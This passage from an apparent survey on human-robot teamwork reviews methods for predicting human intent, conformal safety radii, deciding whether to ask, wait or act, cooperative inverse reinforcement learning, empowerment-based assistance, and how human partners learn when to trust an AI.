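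*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-aware prediction on a real robot moving among up to five people. The method runs 8,192 rollouts for each person, each with a goal and a value of $\beta$ drawn from the robot's current belief. The share of rollouts that end up in an area is the predicted probability that the person will be there. On a graphics processor, this took about eight milliseconds for one person and ten steps, 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor.

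In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, the robot was at first too cautious, because the forecasts for several people covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by excluding fast movements from the forecasts for anyone standing still. The robot then drove among people at up to 1.1 metres per second, with some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for. The trial shows that the method is fast enough for real use. It does not show how much safety the method adds, because Lu and colleagues give no count of the near-misses and compare the robot with no other prediction method.

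### Guarantees that assume people don't react

Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decide how wide a forecast should be. It works with any predictor, even a bad one. The designers record $N$ new examples of people's behaviour and measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual path in each. They use the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these errors as a safety radius. With 99 recordings and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest error, and the next person has at least a 90% probability of staying within that radius of the predicted path throughout.

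If the next person's path is exchangeable with the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. A bad predictor makes the radius larger but does not change this probability.

This guarantee is an average over situations, so it doesn't replace the threshold for acting. Suppose a robot uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible next actions that includes the right one 90% of the time. In 70 situations out of 100, the set contains both a leg and the shelf, so it can't be wrong. All ten permitted errors could then fall in the other 30, where the set contains a single action, and a robot that acted on it would be right only two times in three.

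Exchangeability also fails if people react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as circular. The robot plans its route using the safety radius, the new route changes how people move, and the radius calculated from old recordings is then wrong.

They demonstrated this in a simulation where a pedestrian moved away from a car, using a predictor that ignored the car. The target was 90% coverage, meaning the pedestrian should stay within the safety radius in 90% of runs. Coverage fell to almost zero when they calculated the radius from pedestrians who had no car to react to. When they recalculated the radius after each change to the car's plan, coverage was also near zero in the early rounds, but it recovered once the plan settled.

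Their remedy adds a margin for the change in the robot's plan:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + L\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

Here $q$ is the radius from recordings made under the old plan $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and $L$ bounds how far a change of plan can shift people's paths. Because the new plan depends on the new radius, the method solves for both together. It starts with a large, safe radius and reduces it over several rounds. In the car simulation, it kept coverage at the target with a final radius of about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the methods that lost coverage.

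For human teammates, $L$ is the weak point. The method assumes that a small change in the robot's plan causes at most a proportionally small change in the person's path, but a slightly faster car can make a pedestrian decide not to cross. The car simulation also needed 1,000 runs per round, far more than a new teammate could provide.

An agent can also leave its predicted region without colliding. In a second simulation with quadcopters trained to avoid each other, every method, including those without the extra margin, avoided collisions in all the test runs. Another recent paper, *When Environments Shift* (2026), presents a planner that keeps its guarantees under some changes in the environment, but leaves changes caused by reactions to the robot to future work.

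### Asking, waiting and planning for several intents

A robot can also ask. Suppose a question costs $q$ seconds of the team's time and the answer is always right. Asking then saves $s - q$ seconds, so it beats waiting if $q < s$. It beats acting on the prediction if

$$q < (1-p)(s+c)$$

With $s = 4$, $c = 12$ and a one-second question, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below about 0.94. A five-second question is never worthwhile for a single fetch, so the robot should act when $p$ is above 0.75 and wait when it is below. But if the answer settles the next three fetches, asking saves 7 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for acting on three predictions that are each 80% likely to be right.

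Waiting can also be the best choice when the probability is above the threshold. At $p = 0.8$, acting immediately saves 0.8 seconds on average. If the partner's hand will show in one second which part they want, a robot that waits for that second still saves 3 seconds. The threshold therefore applies only to choices that the robot has to make now, and to those where it would learn nothing by waiting.

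If the robot has more than two options, it can calculate the value of each action under every possible intent and choose the action with the highest average. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2024), in *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making*, use this rule:

$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_j p_j\, Q_j(a)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of intent $j$, and $Q_j(a)$ is the value of the robot's action $a$ if it knows the person has intent $j$. This avoids committing to one guess, but it gives actions no added value for revealing the intent, because each $Q_j$ is calculated as if the robot will know the intent for the rest of the task.

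In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (2025), Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues instead trained a policy that takes the probabilities of all the intents as part of its input, so it can plan for how its uncertainty will change. They tested it in a maze where an AI agent and a simulated person had to visit nine places between them. Each place added 100 points to the reward and each step subtracted 2. The table shows the average reward when the agent knew the person's true intent, inferred it from their movements, or had no information about it.

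| Policy | True intent known | Intent inferred | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with all the probabilities | 776.07 | 775.21 | 773.42 |
| Averages the values of each intent | 769.21 | 764.52 | 754.79 |
| Commits to the likeliest intent | 768.74 | 763.13 | 754.47 |

The policy that committed to one guess gained almost 9 points from inferring the partner's intent, but the policy that planned for uncertainty gained fewer than 2, which is less than the penalty for a single step. A robot that plans for uncertainty may therefore need little information about its partner's current intent, at least in a maze where the remaining places are useful to visit whatever the partner does.

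Handling uncertainty may not account for the whole advantage in the table. Even when the agent knew the true intent, planning with all the probabilities earned about 7 points more than committing to one. The policy may have been better at anticipating what the person would do after reaching the current goal. The simulated person also followed the model that the agent used for inference.

### Cooperative IRL

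In the methods so far, the person acts and the robot interprets. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as a game between two players who share one reward. Both players observe the state, but only the person knows the reward parameters $\theta$. They choose policies to maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

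The robot is rewarded for helping with the person's real goal, so it has a reason to learn about $\theta$ and to hold back when a mistake would greatly reduce its reward. Solving the game gives the thresholds for acting, asking and waiting, if the game includes a way to ask.

A person can have a reason to teach the robot their goal, even if doing so slows their own work. Suppose a person who wants to build a table would finish one second sooner when working alone if they picked up the screwdriver first, which is useful for any piece of furniture. Picking up a leg first would show the robot what they are building and let it save them four seconds, so the team finishes three seconds sooner if the person starts with the leg. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best behaviour for a person working alone can be worse for the team, which undermines the usual IRL assumption that demonstrators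 act as if nobody were learning from them.

Solving the game is hard because the robot has to plan over everything it might believe about the person's goal. Earlier studies mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to building houses in Minecraft, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of the house and the assistant doesn't. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. If only the immediate reward mattered, the assistant would place a block whenever the probability of it being correct was above 0.5.

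AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. It then searches through sequences of moves by both players, using these predictions to estimate the reward. Separating prediction from action helped a great deal. A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn both from the reward alone, built at most 7% of the house because most of its early guesses lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

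To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people, with an experienced human player as the assistant in half of the sessions, and compared several models' predictions. On the actions of people building alone, two models trained only to maximise the reward had negative log-likelihoods of 12.23 and 6.85, compared with 1.89 for behaviour cloning (lower is better). Both reward-trained models had the right house as their goal, so their errors came from how they modelled the way people would build it.

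The cloned model predicted single actions best but completed less of the house than people did. A combined model, which used the cloned policy to guide a search for high-reward actions, scored 1.98 and built at nearly the same rate as people, so the researchers used it to train their final assistant. This suggests using both kinds of model in a team, one learned from recordings to predict what people tend to do and one based on reward to predict where their actions lead.

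In the human study, participants built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human expert, and with the expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed similar ones.

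AssistanceZero solves only the assistant's half of the cooperative game. It learns the best response to a fixed model of the person, so it doesn't work out how a person would teach an assistant that is trying to learn. The players also couldn't ask each other questions. The approach requires a simulator and a well-defined set of possible goals, which blueprints provide but most workplaces lack.

### Helping without inferring a goal

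If the set of possible goals is hard to write down, a robot could try to be useful whatever the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, have the assistant increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^H)} I(a^H; s' \mid s)$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the person's actions $a^H$ and a later state $s'$. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A partner who can reach only one of four bins has an empowerment of 0 bits, and one who can reach all four has 2 bits. A robot following this objective would clear a path to the bins without guessing which one its partner wanted.

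Du and colleagues found that this worked better than goal inference when the goal was ambiguous or missing from the robot's list. In a user study, their faster approximation also helped people with a difficult simulated piloting task. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates empowerment with learned representations of which future states tend to follow the person's actions. This method outperformed earlier ones on synthetic benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, which was too complex for earlier empowerment methods.

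A robot that maximises empowerment tries to keep options open, but finishing a job often closes them. Once a partner has decided to build a table, the most helpful action may be to glue on a leg, even though the wood can then no longer become a stool. A robot that only maximises empowerment has no reason to prefer the table. It also treats all options alike, so it might clear the way to three bins of useless parts and leave the one the partner needs blocked. The approach suits the start of a task, or a partner whose goal the robot can't identify. When a prediction passes the threshold for acting, the robot can help more by using it.

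### The partner has to predict the robot

A person working with a robot also has to judge when to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with people who could accept or override an AI system's advice. The team did better when the AI's errors followed a simple and consistent pattern, because people could learn when not to trust it. One system can therefore be more useful than another with the same accuracy.

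In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to be more accurate can make the team perform worse if the update introduces errors where people have learned to trust the AI. Suppose a robot makes 10 errors in 100 fetches, all of them among the 20 in which it brings a shelf. Its partner has learned to check every shelf, which takes one second and catches the error in time, so the team loses 20 seconds in total. An update reduces the errors to six, but four of them now involve legs, which the partner never checks. The shelf checks still take 20 seconds, and each of the four uncaught errors adds 12, so the team now loses 68 seconds.

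These experiments involved advice, but the same problem arises when a robot uses its predictions to decide when to act. A threshold that is optimal for each fetch may still leave the partner unable to tell when the robot will bring a part, ask or stay put. A simpler rule, such as always asking before fetching a shelf, wastes some good predictions but lets the partner plan around the robot.
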